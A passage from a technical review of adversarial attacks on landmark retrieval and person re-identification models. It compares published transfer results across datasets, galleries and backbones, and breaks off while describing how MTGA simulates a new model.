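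The number of queries limits how precise a score can be. If half the queries still have a correct first result under attack, the 95% confidence interval for rank-1 accuracy is about ±1.7 points with the 3,368 queries of Market-1501 and ±13 points with the 55 queries of Oxford5k. Both figures assume that the queries are independent, which they are not. Oxford5k has five queries for each of its eleven landmarks. If those five always succeeded or failed together, there would in effect be only eleven queries, and the interval would widen to about ±30 points.

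Bootstrapping can take this into account. The tester draws eleven landmarks at random from the eleven, allowing repeats, and takes all their queries with both the clean and the attacked scores. The tester computes a drop rate from these scores, then repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the drop rates is the interval. For re-ID, the tester draws people instead of landmarks. To compare two attacks, the tester applies both to the same draws and computes an interval for the difference. This interval is usually narrower than the separate intervals suggest because both attacks are tested on the same easy and hard queries.

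## Results on new galleries and datasets

The simplest transfer test changes only the gallery and keeps the same model and perturbed queries. Published experiments rarely isolate that change. In the closest ones, the attacker knows the model, crafts the perturbation on one collection of photographs and tests it on another.

### Landmark galleries under a known model

Li and colleagues ran this kind of test by computing their universal pattern on SfM-30k photographs and adding it to Oxford and Paris queries. They used the same model as surrogate and target. The table shows how the list-wise pattern affected a ResNet101 with GeM pooling.

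| Test set | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford5k | 86.24% | 31.73% | 63% |
| ROxford Easy | 80.63% | 29.21% | 64% |
| ROxford Medium | 63.13% | 23.17% | 63% |
| ROxford Hard | 38.51% | 13.01% | 66% |
| Paris6k | 90.66% | 32.07% | 65% |
| RParis Easy | 90.33% | 29.60% | 67% |
| RParis Medium | 74.06% | 25.18% | 66% |
| RParis Hard | 51.69% | 10.35% | 80% |

The pattern cuts mAP by about two thirds on nearly every set. On RParis Medium, the share of correct images among the first ten results falls from 98.29% to 28.86%, so a user sees about three correct images instead of almost ten.

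The pattern clearly also harms retrieval with queries and galleries that were not used to craft it. Li and colleagues give no score for SfM queries in an SfM gallery, so it is unknown how much the effect weakens when the pattern is transferred.

The three protocols score the same ranked lists, so their results are not independent. Still, the 80% on RParis Hard doesn't look like chance, because Hard has the largest drop of the three RParis protocols on all six models that Li and colleagues attacked. Hard matches show the landmark under difficult viewing conditions, so they probably start farther from the query, and a smaller shift is enough to put wrong images ahead of them. But the same reasoning should apply to ROxford, where Hard has the largest drop on only four of the six models.

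Comparing the original Oxford and Paris sets gives a better idea of how far a result from one gallery predicts the result on another:

| Model | Oxford5k, clean | Attacked | Drop rate | Paris6k, clean | Attacked | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, MAC | 57.11% | 27.88% | 51% | 65.64% | 41.15% | 37% |
| AlexNet, GeM | 59.86% | 26.48% | 56% | 73.66% | 37.17% | 50% |
| VGG-16, MAC | 81.45% | 35.57% | 56% | 88.31% | 25.38% | 71% |
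| VGG-16, GeM | 85.24% | 41.94% | 51% | 86.28% | 32.29% | 63% |
| ResNet101, MAC | 81.69% | 34.08% | 58% | 83.55% | 34.63% | 59% |
| ResNet101, GeM | 86.24% | 31.73% | 63% | 90.66% | 32.07% | 65% |

The two ResNet101 models lose about the same share of their score on both sets. The AlexNet models lose more on Oxford5k and the VGG-16 models lose more on Paris6k, by up to 15 points. So neither set is consistently easier to attack, and the close agreement for ResNet101 may not hold for another backbone. Each set has only eleven landmarks, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

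### What a larger gallery would change

The Oxford and Paris galleries hold a few thousand images, while a real search service may hold millions. Size alone changes what a score means: three correct matches at the very bottom of the list give an AP of 0.216 in a gallery of ten, but 0.002 in a gallery of a thousand. The score of a random ranking depends on size too. For R correct matches among N images, its expected AP is

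r = ( H + (R − 1)(N − H) / (N − 1) ) / N

where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. With three matches, r is 0.45 in the gallery of ten and 0.009 in the gallery of a thousand. An attacked AP of 0.25 is therefore worse than chance in the small gallery and far better than chance in the large one. A tester who reports r next to the clean and attacked scores makes this visible.

In the landmark galleries, r is close to the share of images that are correct. For RParis Medium, it is about 4%, based on the label counts of Radenović and colleagues, with an average of about 244 correct matches per original query. The universal pattern lowers mAP there to 25.18%, which is still much higher than a random order would give.

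Adding images to a gallery can move the drop rate in either direction. Take the earlier ten-image example, in which an attack moves three matches from ranks 1, 2 and 4 to ranks 5, 8 and 10, and add 990 wrong images:

| Gallery | Clean AP | Attacked AP | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original ten images | 0.917 | 0.250 | 73% |
| 990 more, of which 99 rank above the matches for the perturbed query only | 0.917 | 0.019 | 98% |
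| 990 more, of which 5 rank above the matches for the clean query only | 0.262 | 0.250 | 5% |

The attack looks almost perfect if the new images cluster around the perturbed query, but harmless if they cluster around the clean query, because that query already returned poor results before the attack.

The obvious large-scale test is to add the million distractors that Radenović and colleagues supply. They searched 4.1 million photographs with all 70 queries, using three retrieval methods, and kept the million that most often ranked ahead of correct matches. Those queries were clean, so the selection favours images close to clean queries, and there is no reason to expect the same images to be close to perturbed ones. A test with this set could therefore understate the damage from perturbed queries.

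A random million distractors from the same source would favour neither kind of query, and it seems worth testing with both the random and the selected sets. Weak models are poor candidates for either test because an attack can't lower their mAP by much. An AlexNet without landmark training, for example, has a clean mAP of only 11.8% on RParis Medium with the selected distractors and 16.2% with random ones.

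The distractors must also contain no correct matches. Radenović and colleagues found Oxford and Paris landmarks in the older Oxford100k distractor set. When a clean query retrieves one of these images, it counts as an error, which lowers the clean score and makes the attack look weaker. For their own set, they excluded photographs from the UK, France and Las Vegas (which has replicas of the Eiffel Tower and the Arc de Triomphe), then inspected the top 2,000 results for each landmark by hand.

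Attacks tested against a gallery of this size are hard to find. Li and colleagues used the Oxford and Paris sets without distractors. Tolias and colleagues tested their targeted attack on ROxford, RParis, Holidays and Copydays.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) also covers ROxford and RParis, with an attack that distorts the query's embedding as much as possible. In its examples from MS-COCO, which has a broader range of subjects, only one of the three models shown still returns sensible neighbours at a perturbation budget of 4. Because the attack computes a new perturbation for each query, its success on several collections is little evidence of transfer.

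Few studies therefore seem to have measured how a very large gallery affects an adversarial query, although a tester would have to embed the distractors only once per model.

### From one re-ID dataset to another

For re-ID, Wang and colleagues trained their mis-ranking generator against AlignedReID on one dataset, then used it to perturb queries from a second dataset and attack an AlignedReID trained on that second dataset. The budget was 16. Their cross-dataset table lists only scores under attack, so the clean scores below come from their white-box experiments, which don't include AlignedReID on DukeMTMC or MSMT17.

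| Generator's dataset | Target's dataset | Rank-1, clean | Rank-1, attacked | Rank-10, attacked | mAP, clean | mAP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | CUHK03 | 61.5% | 4.9% | 12.1% | 59.6% | 6.0% |
| CUHK03 | Market-1501 | 91.8% | 34.3% | 58.6% | 79.1% | 28.2% |
| Market-1501 | DukeMTMC | – | 17.7% | 32.6% | – | 14.2% |
| Market-1501 | MSMT17 | – | 35.1% | 55.8% | – | 27.0% |

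On Market-1501, the cross-dataset attack is much weaker than the white-box one, although Wang and colleagues conclude that cross-dataset attacks are almost as successful. The white-box attack cuts rank-1 accuracy by 98%, to 1.4%, while the attack with a generator trained on CUHK03 cuts it by 63%, to 34.3%. Only the attack on CUHK03 comes close to the white-box result, leaving a rank-1 accuracy of 4.9%.

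The clean scores for the other two datasets are missing, so the exact drop rates are unknown, but they have upper limits because a clean score can't exceed 100%. Even if AlignedReID's clean score on MSMT17 were 100%, a fall to 35.1% would be a drop of only 65%. On DukeMTMC, where the score after the attack is 17.7%, the limit is 82%, and the true figure is probably lower. The four other models that Wang and colleagues tested on DukeMTMC have clean rank-1 scores between 71.4% and 76.5%, and falling from that range to 17.7% would be a drop of 75% to 77%.

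So the claim holds for one of the four cases, and the baseline for that case is questionable. The white-box rank-1, rank-5 and rank-10 scores printed for CUHK03 are identical to those for Market-1501, which suggests a copying error. The rank-1 score is still plausible, because the ordinary signed-step attack also left rank-1 accuracy at 1.4% on CUHK03.

Wang and colleagues emphasize MSMT17 because it covers many scenes and times of day, and they take their result as proof that the attack works in real scenes. The attack does lower retrieval accuracy there, assuming the clean scores were reasonably high. But more than half of the perturbed queries still have a correct match among the first ten results, so an operator who looks through those results would often find the person.

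The table also shows that the attack's effect depends heavily on the target dataset. The same Market-1501 generator leaves rank-1 scores of 4.9%, 17.7% and 35.1% on three datasets, so testing only on CUHK03 would give a very different impression from testing only on MSMT17.

### Newer results with clean scores

Bian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion*, provide the clean scores that Wang and colleagues' table lacks, though for a different model. Their surrogate is an IDE model trained on DukeMTMC, and their targets are IDE models trained on three other datasets. They retrained the mis-ranking generator in this setting and tested it alongside their own AP-Attack, a generator that also learns from text descriptions of clothing, hair and shoes. Both have a budget of 8. The table gives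 mAP:

| Target's dataset | Clean | Mis-ranking generator | Drop rate | AP-Attack | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSMT17 | 41.9% | 15.2% | 64% | 4.2% | 90% |
| Market-1501 | 75.5% | 26.9% | 64% | 7.6% | 90% |
| CUHK03 | 52.3% | 11.1% | 79% | 5.3% | 90% |

CUHK03 is again the easiest target for the mis-ranking generator, even though the generator was trained this time on a different dataset and with a different surrogate. This makes it more likely that the good result on CUHK03 in the 2020 paper was due at least partly to CUHK03 and the models trained on it.

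Attacked mAP is far lower on MSMT17 (15.2%) than on Market-1501 (26.9%), but the drop rate is the same because MSMT17 also has a lower clean score. Ranking the datasets by attacked score alone would make MSMT17 seem more vulnerable.

AP-Attack causes almost exactly the same percentage drop on all three datasets. A new dataset therefore does not necessarily protect the target much, at least between models with this architecture, even at half of Wang and colleagues' budget. The paper gives no white-box score for AP-Attack, but since the drop is 90%, the change of dataset can have reduced it by at most 10 points.

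In a second result from 2025, *Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification* trains its generator on RGBNT201, a campus dataset of 201 people, again with a budget of 8. The attack lowers the average mAP of eight models trained on Market-1501 from 76.7% to 33.8%, a relative drop of 56%. Because the targets also have different architectures from the surrogate, this figure doesn't isolate how much the new dataset weakens the attack. Comparable cross-dataset figures from 2026 are hard to find.

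### Queries that are unfamiliar to the target

In all these re-ID tests, the target model searches images like those it was trained on, but a deployed system may not. Bian and colleagues test both situations in their MTGA experiments, using the same generator and the same three target models, all trained on Market-1501. The figures are averages over the three models at a budget of 8.

| Queries and gallery | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP | Fall in points | Drop rate |
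|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 77.6% | 24.9% | 52.7 | 67.9% |
| VIPeR | 38.0% | 21.0% | 17.0 | 44.7% |

Because the models stay the same, this comparison isolates the change of queries and gallery, which Wang and colleagues' table does not. The result is still hard to interpret, because the attack is much weaker on VIPeR when measured by the drop rate, but the system does slightly worse there when measured by the attacked score.

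Because the clean score is only 38.0%, the attack can't remove the 52.7 points it removed on Market-1501. The low clean score doesn't limit the drop rate, which could in principle still approach 100%. The 21.0% that remains also has room to fall before it reaches the score of a random order, which would be an mAP of about 1.1% if the gallery held one image of each of VIPeR's 632 people.

Queries that had already failed before the attack lower the measured drop rate. A VIPeR query whose only correct match is at rank 50 has an AP of 0.02. Pushing the match down to rank 500 lowers AP by only 0.018, whereas an accidental move up to rank 4 raises it by 0.23. Failed queries can therefore add almost nothing to the measured damage, and a few that improve by chance can offset some of the damage to other queries.

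There may also be a selection effect. On an unfamiliar dataset, the queries a model still gets right are probably those that look most like their matching photographs, so a perturbation has to move them farther to separate them from those matches.

The averages can't distinguish these explanations from a real loss of transfer, but per-query results could. A tester could take only the queries whose first result was correct before the attack and compare the share that lose it on each dataset. If the shares are similar, most of the gap in drop rate comes from queries that had already failed. If the share is still lower on VIPeR, either the perturbation transfers less well to those queries or they were easier matches to begin with. Comparing queries with similar clean distances to their nearest correct and wrong images would help distinguish these two causes.

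## Results on unseen backbones

Published results vary in how much of an attack's effect carries over to a new backbone. In landmark retrieval, a universal pattern loses most of its effect. In re-ID, perturbed queries often remove more than 80% of the mAP of networks the attacker never used.

### Six landmark models

Li and colleagues crafted a list-wise universal pattern on each of their six landmark models and tested it on all six. The table gives mean drop rates in percent, averaged over the same 14 scores as their white-box results. Rows are surrogate models and columns are target models.

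| Surrogate | AlexNet, MAC | AlexNet, GeM | VGG-16, MAC | VGG-16, GeM | ResNet101, MAC | ResNet101, GeM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, MAC | 48.33 | 34.94 | 13.60 | 10.78 | 8.57 | 11.27 |
| AlexNet, GeM | 38.18 | 56.88 | 14.31 | 12.00 | 7.64 | 12.22 |
| VGG-16, MAC | 14.68 | 15.26 | 67.96 | 60.16 | 18.46 | 19.32 |
| VGG-16, GeM | 15.66 | 16.30 | 66.16 | 63.72 | 18.24 | 19.87 |
| ResNet101, MAC | 16.38 | 15.53 | 23.59 | 19.62 | 62.60 | 58.25 |
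| ResNet101, GeM | 14.27 | 14.29 | 23.94 | 22.35 | 67.91 | 68.47 |

A pattern removes an average of 61% of the score on the model it came from. It removes 54% on the same backbone with the other kind of pooling, and an average of 16% on a different backbone, where the 24 individual results range from 7.6% to 23.9%.

The choice of surrogate makes some difference. Patterns from AlexNet remove 11% on the other backbones, compared with 17% for VGG-16 and 19% for ResNet101. Transfer is strongest when ResNet101 patterns are used against VGG-16, where they remove 22%, but this is still about a third of what VGG-16 patterns remove on VGG-16 itself.

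Models with the same backbone can share starting weights as well as an architecture. Li and colleagues started from backbones trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned them on landmarks, so the MAC and GeM versions of VGG-16 presumably began with the same weights. To see how much this matters, they also crafted patterns on the ImageNet networks before any landmark training. These patterns removed 32.98% of the score of AlexNet with GeM and 28.85% of that of VGG-16 with GeM. Patterns from other backbones removed only about 15% and 16% on those two targets, even though their surrogates had been fine-tuned on landmarks.

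The control pattern, made on a network with random weights, did little damage, which suggests that a shared architecture contributes little without shared training. This isn't conclusive, because an untrained network is a poor surrogate for any model. A better test would be to train the same architecture twice from different starting weights and transfer a pattern from one copy to the other.

### Why GeM patterns transfer better than MAC patterns

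The pattern crafted on ResNet101 with GeM does more damage to ResNet101 with MAC (67.91%) than the MAC model's own pattern does (62.60%). On the other two backbones, the GeM pattern does not beat the MAC model's own, but it transfers better to the MAC model than the MAC pattern does to the GeM model. On AlexNet, the GeM pattern does 79% as much damage to the MAC model as that model's own pattern, while the MAC pattern does only 61% as much damage to the GeM model as the GeM model's own pattern. On VGG-16, the figures are 97% and 94%.

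The gradients offer a possible explanation. For a feature map with n positions and activations xᵢ, GeM computes

f = ( (1/n) Σ xᵢᵖ )^(1/p)

and its gradient at position i is

∂f/∂xᵢ = (1/n) · (xᵢ / f)^(p−1)

With GeM pooling, every active position contributes to the gradient, and strong activations contribute more. MAC keeps only the largest activation, so the gradient is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. If an update lowers that activation, the next largest may replace it. A pattern crafted through GeM is updated using gradients from the whole image at each step, which could make it more effective even against a MAC model. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and the table has only one run per model.

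### Re-ID queries on other networks

Re-ID results look very different. Zheng and colleagues crafted ODFA queries on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16 and submitted them to a DenseNet-121. The DenseNet's rank-1 accuracy fell from 89.96% to 10.24%, and its mAP fell by 89%, from 73.39% to 7.88%. The share of queries with a correct match in the top ten fell from 97.48% to 25.71%. The attack cut mAP by 99% on the ResNet-50 itself, so most of its effect transferred.

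Wang and colleagues trained their mis-ranking generator against AlignedReID and tested it on three other Market-1501 models, also with a budget of 16. Their cross-model table lists only scores under attack, so the clean scores and the results of attacking each target directly come from their white-box table.

| Target | Rank-1, clean | Rank-1, transferred | Rank-1, direct attack | mAP, clean | mAP, transferred | Drop in mAP, transferred |
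|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCB | 88.6% | 31.7% | 5.0% | 70.7% | 22.9% | 68% |
| HACNN | 90.6% | 14.8% | 0.9% | 75.3% | 13.4% | 82% |
| LSRO | 89.9% | 17.0% | 0.9% | 77.2% | 14.8% | 81% |

LSRO is a DenseNet-121 trained with extra generated images, so the 81% is loosely comparable to the 89% for ODFA. The attacks and surrogates differ, but both attacks leave the DenseNet with little of its original score.

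PCB is the most resistant to the transferred queries. Of these queries, 53.2% still have a correct match among its first ten results. PCB computes separate features for horizontal strips of the body and is usually built on a ResNet-50, the most common backbone in re-ID, so an unusual backbone is unlikely to explain its resistance. Wang and colleagues suspect that the resistance comes from the testing procedure, in which PCB combines the embeddings of an image and its mirror image. An attacker who doesn't know about the mirroring has no reason to make the perturbation work in both orientations.

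### Changing the dataset as well

In what Wang and colleagues call the most challenging setting, the generator is still trained against AlignedReID on Market-1501, but the target's architecture and dataset are both new. They say they picked the combinations at random.

| Target | Dataset | Rank-1, clean | Rank-1, attacked | mAP, clean | mAP, attacked | Drop in mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCB | CUHK03 | 50.6% | 6.9% | 48.6% | 8.2% | 83% |
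| HACNN | CUHK03 | 48.0% | 3.6% | 47.6% | 4.6% | 90% |
| LSRO | DukeMTMC | 72.0% | 19.4% | 55.2% | 15.2% | 72% |
| MuDeep (4,000 pixels) | CUHK03 | 32.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 16.2% | 46% |

PCB and HACNN lose more when both the dataset and the model change than when only the model changes, which is odd, since changing the dataset as well shouldn't help the attacker. The likely reason is CUHK03, which was also the easiest target when only the dataset changed. For LSRO on DukeMTMC, the drop shrinks from 81% to 72%, as expected.

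The MuDeep experiment differs from the others because the attack changed only 4,000 pixels of each query, about an eighth of a 256 × 128 image. The noise on those pixels may also have exceeded the budget of 16, as it did in some of the white-box tests that changed few pixels. MuDeep kept 60% of its rank-1 score, although Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack fooled all four systems.

### When full access does less damage than transfer

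A transferred attack can do more damage than a white-box attack on the same architecture, as results on PCB show. All the attacks below have a budget of 16 and use Market-1501. The two papers use separately trained copies of PCB, with clean rank-1 scores of 92.70% and 88.6%.

| Attack | Tested by | Access to PCB | Rank-1 | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | Zheng and colleagues | Full | 73.04% | 52.07% |
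| Least-likely class | Zheng and colleagues | Full | 72.51% | 50.21% |
| Fast-gradient sign | Zheng and colleagues | Full | 37.11% | 24.40% |
| ODFA | Zheng and colleagues | Full | 34.00% | 21.52% |
| Mis-ranking generator, from AlignedReID | Wang and colleagues | None | 31.7% | 22.9% |
| PGD | Wang and colleagues | Full | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| Mis-ranking generator | Wang and colleagues | Full | 5.0% | 4.3% |

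ODFA with full access to PCB does about as much damage as the mis-ranking generator does without any access. ODFA queries made on a ResNet-50 do much more damage to a DenseNet-121, even though they were not made for it. PCB's 34.0% rank-1 under white-box ODFA is far above its worst case, since other white-box attacks lower rank-1 to about 5%.

The strongest possible white-box attack sets an upper limit on what an attacker without access can achieve, because an attacker with full access can do all the same things, including submitting a query crafted on another model. But a tester never has the strongest possible attack, and the one they use may work badly on a particular design.

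In the results from Zheng and colleagues, the basic iterative method does 36 points less damage than the one-step fast-gradient sign method, although both lower the same class score. This is a warning sign, because careful optimisation should beat a single crude step. Either the gradients are misleading or the crude step does its damage in some other way.

One possible explanation is the amount of distortion. The single step changes nearly every pixel by the full 16 units, while small steps that keep changing direction change many pixels by less. Randomly adding or subtracting 16 at each pixel would show how much of the damage comes from distortion alone. Another possible explanation is PCB's use of a mirrored copy of the image, if the attack computed gradients for only one orientation.

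For a robustness report, this suggests running both kinds of attack on every target and keeping the worse result for each query. Transferring queries already made for another model takes almost no extra work.

### Convolutional and transformer targets

The targets so far are convolutional networks, which process an image through small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and combines information across all of them. Bian and colleagues include two ViTs, TransReID and PAT, among their eight unseen models.

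The clearest comparison is their rerun of the mis-ranking generator, which uses an IDE model trained on DukeMTMC as the only surrogate and a budget of 8. In the left half of the table, the target models were also trained on DukeMTMC and are tested with DukeMTMC queries. In the right half, the targets were trained on Market-1501 and are tested with Market-1501 queries. All scores are mAP.

| Target | DukeMTMC, clean | Attacked | Drop | Market-1501, clean | Attacked | Drop |
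|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOT | 76.2% | 14.4% | 81% | 85.4% | 46.3% | 46% |
| LSRO | 55.0% | 6.8% | 88% | 77.2% | 36.7% | 52% |
| MuDeep | 43.0% | 8.0% | 81% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 76% |
| AlignedReID | 69.7% | 16.5% | 76% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 40% |
| MGN | 66.2% | 8.4% | 87% | 82.1% | 46.7% | 43% |
| HACNN | 60.2% | 8.8% | 85% | 75.2% | 27.0% | 64% |
| TransReID (transformer) | 79.6% | 34.5% | 57% | 86.6% | 65.2% | 25% |
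| PAT (transformer) | 70.6% | 42.9% | 39% | 78.4% | 63.4% | 19% |

On DukeMTMC, the six convolutional models lose 83% of their mAP on average and the two transformers lose 48%. PAT ranks perturbed queries about as well as MuDeep ranks clean ones (42.9% against 43.0%).

Among the convolutional models, similarity to the surrogate hardly matters. BOT has a ResNet backbone, like the IDE surrogate, but loses slightly less than LSRO, which has a DenseNet. In the landmark table, by contrast, the loss depended almost entirely on the backbone.

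In the right half of the table, changing both the model and the dataset weakens the attack more than changing either alone, at least at this budget. This corrects the impression left by Wang and colleagues' combined results. When both change, the average drop falls from 83% to 54% for convolutional targets and from 48% to 22% for transformers. BOT's 46% drop is well below the 64% drop the same generator caused in an IDE model trained on Market-1501, where only the dataset had changed. On VIPeR queries, the Market-1501 versions of TransReID and PAT lose 27% and 17%, so transformers are no easier to attack on that dataset.

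These results do not prove that transformers are inherently more robust, because the surrogate was convolutional and the transformers were the targets least like it. When Bian and colleagues trained the generator with all three of their surrogates, including the ViT, and all three datasets, the attack reduced mAP on DukeMTMC to 16.3% for TransReID and 22.3% for PAT, drops of 80% and 68%. Transfer attacks can therefore clearly work against transformers. It is uncertain how much of the gain comes from the ViT, because the other surrogate and the extra images were added at the same time.

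The results don't include the reverse experiment, with a ViT as the only surrogate and convolutional networks as targets. If those targets also lose around half their mAP, transfer is weaker between the two families of network in both directions. If they lose 80% or more, transformers are probably harder targets in their own right.

### CLIP and self-supervised models

Newer re-ID systems often start from a network with broader pretraining than ImageNet labels provide. CLIP-ReID starts from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. PASS uses self-supervised pretraining, in which the network first learns from unlabeled images. Bian and colleagues tested their attack, MTGA, on Market-1501 versions of both systems and on PGFA, which uses auxiliary features and was trained on a version of DukeMTMC with partly hidden pedestrians.

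| Target | Rank-1, clean | Rank-1, attacked | mAP, clean | mAP, attacked | Drop in mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | 96.3% | 16.4% | 92.2% | 15.9% | 83% |
| CLIP-ReID | 95.5% | 53.7% | 89.6% | 46.8% | 48% |
| PGFA | 51.4% | 6.5% | 37.3% | 5.4% | 86% |

PASS has the best clean scores of the three but lost most of that accuracy under attack, so neither high accuracy nor self-supervised pretraining protected it. CLIP-ReID held up much better, although nearly half of its queries no longer return a correct first match. The same attack cut mAP by 56% for the Market-1501 TransReID and 48% for PAT, so CLIP-ReID's losses are in line with those of ordinary transformers, and these results don't show that the captions helped.

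These figures come from a single strong attack whose surrogates included a ViT. An attack crafted on a single ResNet might be far less effective against CLIP-ReID. The results also cover only networks that were further trained for re-ID. A search tool that uses unmodified embeddings from CLIP or the self-supervised network DINO would need to be tested separately.

### Why the landmark patterns transfer so poorly

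The landmark and re-ID experiments differ in several ways besides the task, so they aren't enough to conclude that landmark systems are safer from transferred attacks than re-ID systems.

Li and colleagues give no value for the perturbation budget ε, so a direct comparison is impossible. Halving the re-ID budget from 16 to 8 doesn't close the gap, since the mis-ranking generator still removes most of the mAP of convolutional targets at 8. The landmark patterns are weaker even on their own model, though, removing 61% of the score while ODFA removes 99%.

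The two percentages understate how much this matters, because a drop rate can't exceed 100%. Once an attack has ruined the ranking on its surrogate, making it stronger changes nothing there, but may do further damage on other models, where the attack is less well targeted. The re-ID attacks may therefore have extra strength that the landmark patterns lack. Running the six-by-six landmark test at several stated budgets would show whether this is true.

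A universal pattern, which is the same for every query, can transfer well between backbones, though perturbations made for each image may transfer better. Re-ID offers a fairly direct test, because Bian and colleagues retrained MUAP, a universal attack, with the same surrogate, dataset and budget as the per-image generator. MUAP lowered the average mAP of the eight DukeMTMC models from 65.0% to 19.9%, a mean drop rate of 69.4%, compared with 73.1% for the generator.

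It doesn't always. MetaAttack's universal pattern, which Bian and colleagues tested without the colour shift, removed 80% of the mAP of BOT, the model with a plain ResNet like the surrogate's, but only 5% to 29% on each of the other seven, or 16% on average. That is the landmark result almost exactly, in re-ID and at a known budget. (It is a little unfair to MetaAttack, which was designed to work with its colour shift.)

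To my mind, this comparison is the strongest reason to doubt that the task explains the gap.

The mean drop rates of two universal patterns with the same surrogate and budget differ by more than 40 points, so the design of the attack can matter as much as the content of the images. MUAP includes a smoothness term meant to help transfer, and Li and colleagues' objective has no comparable term.

A landmark pattern must be resized to fit each query image, while a re-ID pattern does not. Li and colleagues tested the effect of resizing only when the surrogate and target were the same model, so it is unknown whether resizing hurts transfer between backbones. Repeating the cross-network test with every query at one fixed size would answer this.

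The way photographs are framed may also affect transfer. When Wang and colleagues limited their attack to an eighth of the pixels, most of the pixels it changed were on the upper body. If re-ID networks generally rely on that region, a perturbation there is likely to work against all of them. Photographs of buildings have no such fixed region.

Shared pretraining is the one factor that Li and colleagues tested across models. It helps to explain why patterns transfer within a backbone, but it doesn't explain the gap between the tasks. The six models in their study were all trained on ImageNet and then on the same landmark photographs, yet patterns still transferred poorly between backbones, so shared training data was evidently not enough for good transfer.

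Testing a per-image attack on landmarks would remove much of the uncertainty. The public ODFA code for landmarks attacks both a ResNet-101 and a VGG16, so a tester could save queries perturbed at budgets of 4, 8 and 16 on one network and submit them to the other.

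## What improves transfer

Attacks crafted on the same surrogate can differ widely in how well they transfer. The effect of the objective is hard to isolate, because a paper that introduces a new objective often also adds a new generator, more training images or extra surrogate models. Bian and colleagues retrained eight earlier attacks for their MTGA experiments, and the results help separate some of these causes.

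### Eight attacks on one surrogate

Every attack in the table has a budget of 8 and uses an IDE model trained on DukeMTMC as its surrogate. The mis-ranking generator, MUAP and MetaAttack are re-ID attacks, and the other five are generators designed for image classification. The "new dataset" column gives the drop in mAP for a target IDE model trained on Market-1501, which has the same architecture as the surrogate. The other two columns give the mean drop rate over the eight unseen models, computed from their average mAP.

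| Attack | New dataset | New architectures | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaAttack | 94.4% | 24.6% | 22.3% |
| PDCL-Attack | 90.2% | 70.8% | 49.5% |
| LTP | 87.9% | 53.0% | 25.3% |
| GAP | 86.2% | 63.3% | 32.7% |
| CDA | 82.4% | 67.6% | 30.0% |
| BIA | 80.4% | 32.9% | 21.9% |
| MUAP | 74.4% | 69.4% | 48.1% |
| Mis-ranking generator | 64.4% | 73.1% | 43.8% |

MetaAttack does the most damage on a new dataset and the least on new architectures, while the mis-ranking generator does the opposite. Only PDCL-Attack comes near the top on both. Transfer to a new dataset and transfer to new architectures are therefore separate qualities, and a paper that tests only one of them could make either MetaAttack or the mis-ranking generator look like the best attack.

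One possible explanation is shared starting weights, which also seemed to help the landmark patterns transfer within a backbone. An attack can then succeed on the new dataset by exploiting weaknesses specific to the IDE network, but this doesn't help against a DenseNet or a transformer. MetaAttack and LTP fall to near the bottom when the architecture and the dataset both change, so success on a new dataset alone is a poor predictor of success when the architecture changes too.

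The table doesn't show that the mis-ranking loss improves transfer. On new architectures, the mis-ranking generator beats PDCL-Attack by only 2.3 points, with one run of each. It beats GAP by 10 points there but trails it by 22 on the new dataset, where mAP is 26.9% after its attack and 10.4% after GAP's. The mis-ranking generator and GAP also differ in more than their loss, and the discriminator alone changed rank-1 by 29 points in one of Wang and colleagues' white-box tests.

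Bian and colleagues suggest that GAP, CDA, LTP and BIA do only moderately well because their classification losses don't suit retrieval. That explanation fits some of the results on new architectures, but on the new dataset all four beat both MUAP and the mis-ranking generator. It also doesn't fit LTP and BIA well, since they attack a layer of the surrogate's features. Bian, Liu and colleagues report in *Supplementary Material for “Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification”* that these two attacks transferred best in re-ID when they targeted the last feature layer.

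### MetaAttack and the simulated dataset

*Learning to Attack Real-World Models for Person Re-identification via Virtual-Guided Meta-Learning* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) describes MetaAttack, a method for crafting one universal pattern meant to work even on datasets the attacker has never seen. It simulates the change of dataset while crafting the pattern, using meta-learning, a family of methods that train on many small simulated tasks.

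The rehearsal needs a second dataset, and they chose PersonX, a set of computer-generated pedestrians. Its makers can control pose, viewpoint, lighting and background, whereas a real dataset has whatever its few cameras happened to record. Each update of the pattern δ has three steps:

1. Add δ to a batch of real images, compute the loss and take one trial step, which gives a temporary pattern δ′.
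2. Add δ′ to a batch of PersonX images and compute the loss again.
3. Go back to δ and update it to reduce the sum of the two losses.

In symbols, the attack minimises

L_real(δ) + L_PersonX(δ′)

The second term depends on δ through the trial step. It is low when a step that helps on real images also helps on synthetic ones. Ordinary training on a mixture of the two datasets would not measure this.

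The loss is mostly Li and colleagues' pair-wise objective, computed with 512 cluster centres. A smaller term makes the second-nearest centre a better match than the nearest.

MetaAttack simulates a change of images many times during training but uses only one re-ID model, which would explain why it causes a 94% drop when the images change and only a 25% drop when the network changes. When Bian and colleagues retrained it on three surrogates and three real datasets, its mean drop rate on new architectures rose from 24.6% to 63.4%. But the attack became weaker against the IDE model trained on Market-1501, whose mAP under attack rose from 4.2% to 20.2%. A fixed pattern that has to work on three networks probably can't exploit any one of them as fully as a pattern trained on one network can.

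These results leave out MetaAttack's colour shift, so they understate what the complete attack can do. The journal version, *Towards Robust Person Re-identification by Defending Against Universal Attackers* (Yang, Weng and colleagues, 2022), adds this shift to imitate the difference between two cameras. The attack learns a function that maps every colour to a nearby one, and applies it to every pixel before adding the pattern.

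### How MTGA simulates a new model

MTGA extends the rehearsal to the network. Its generator learns from three surrogates (IDE, PCB and a vision transformer) and three datasets, and each training round contains five simulated attacks. A simulated attack works as follows:

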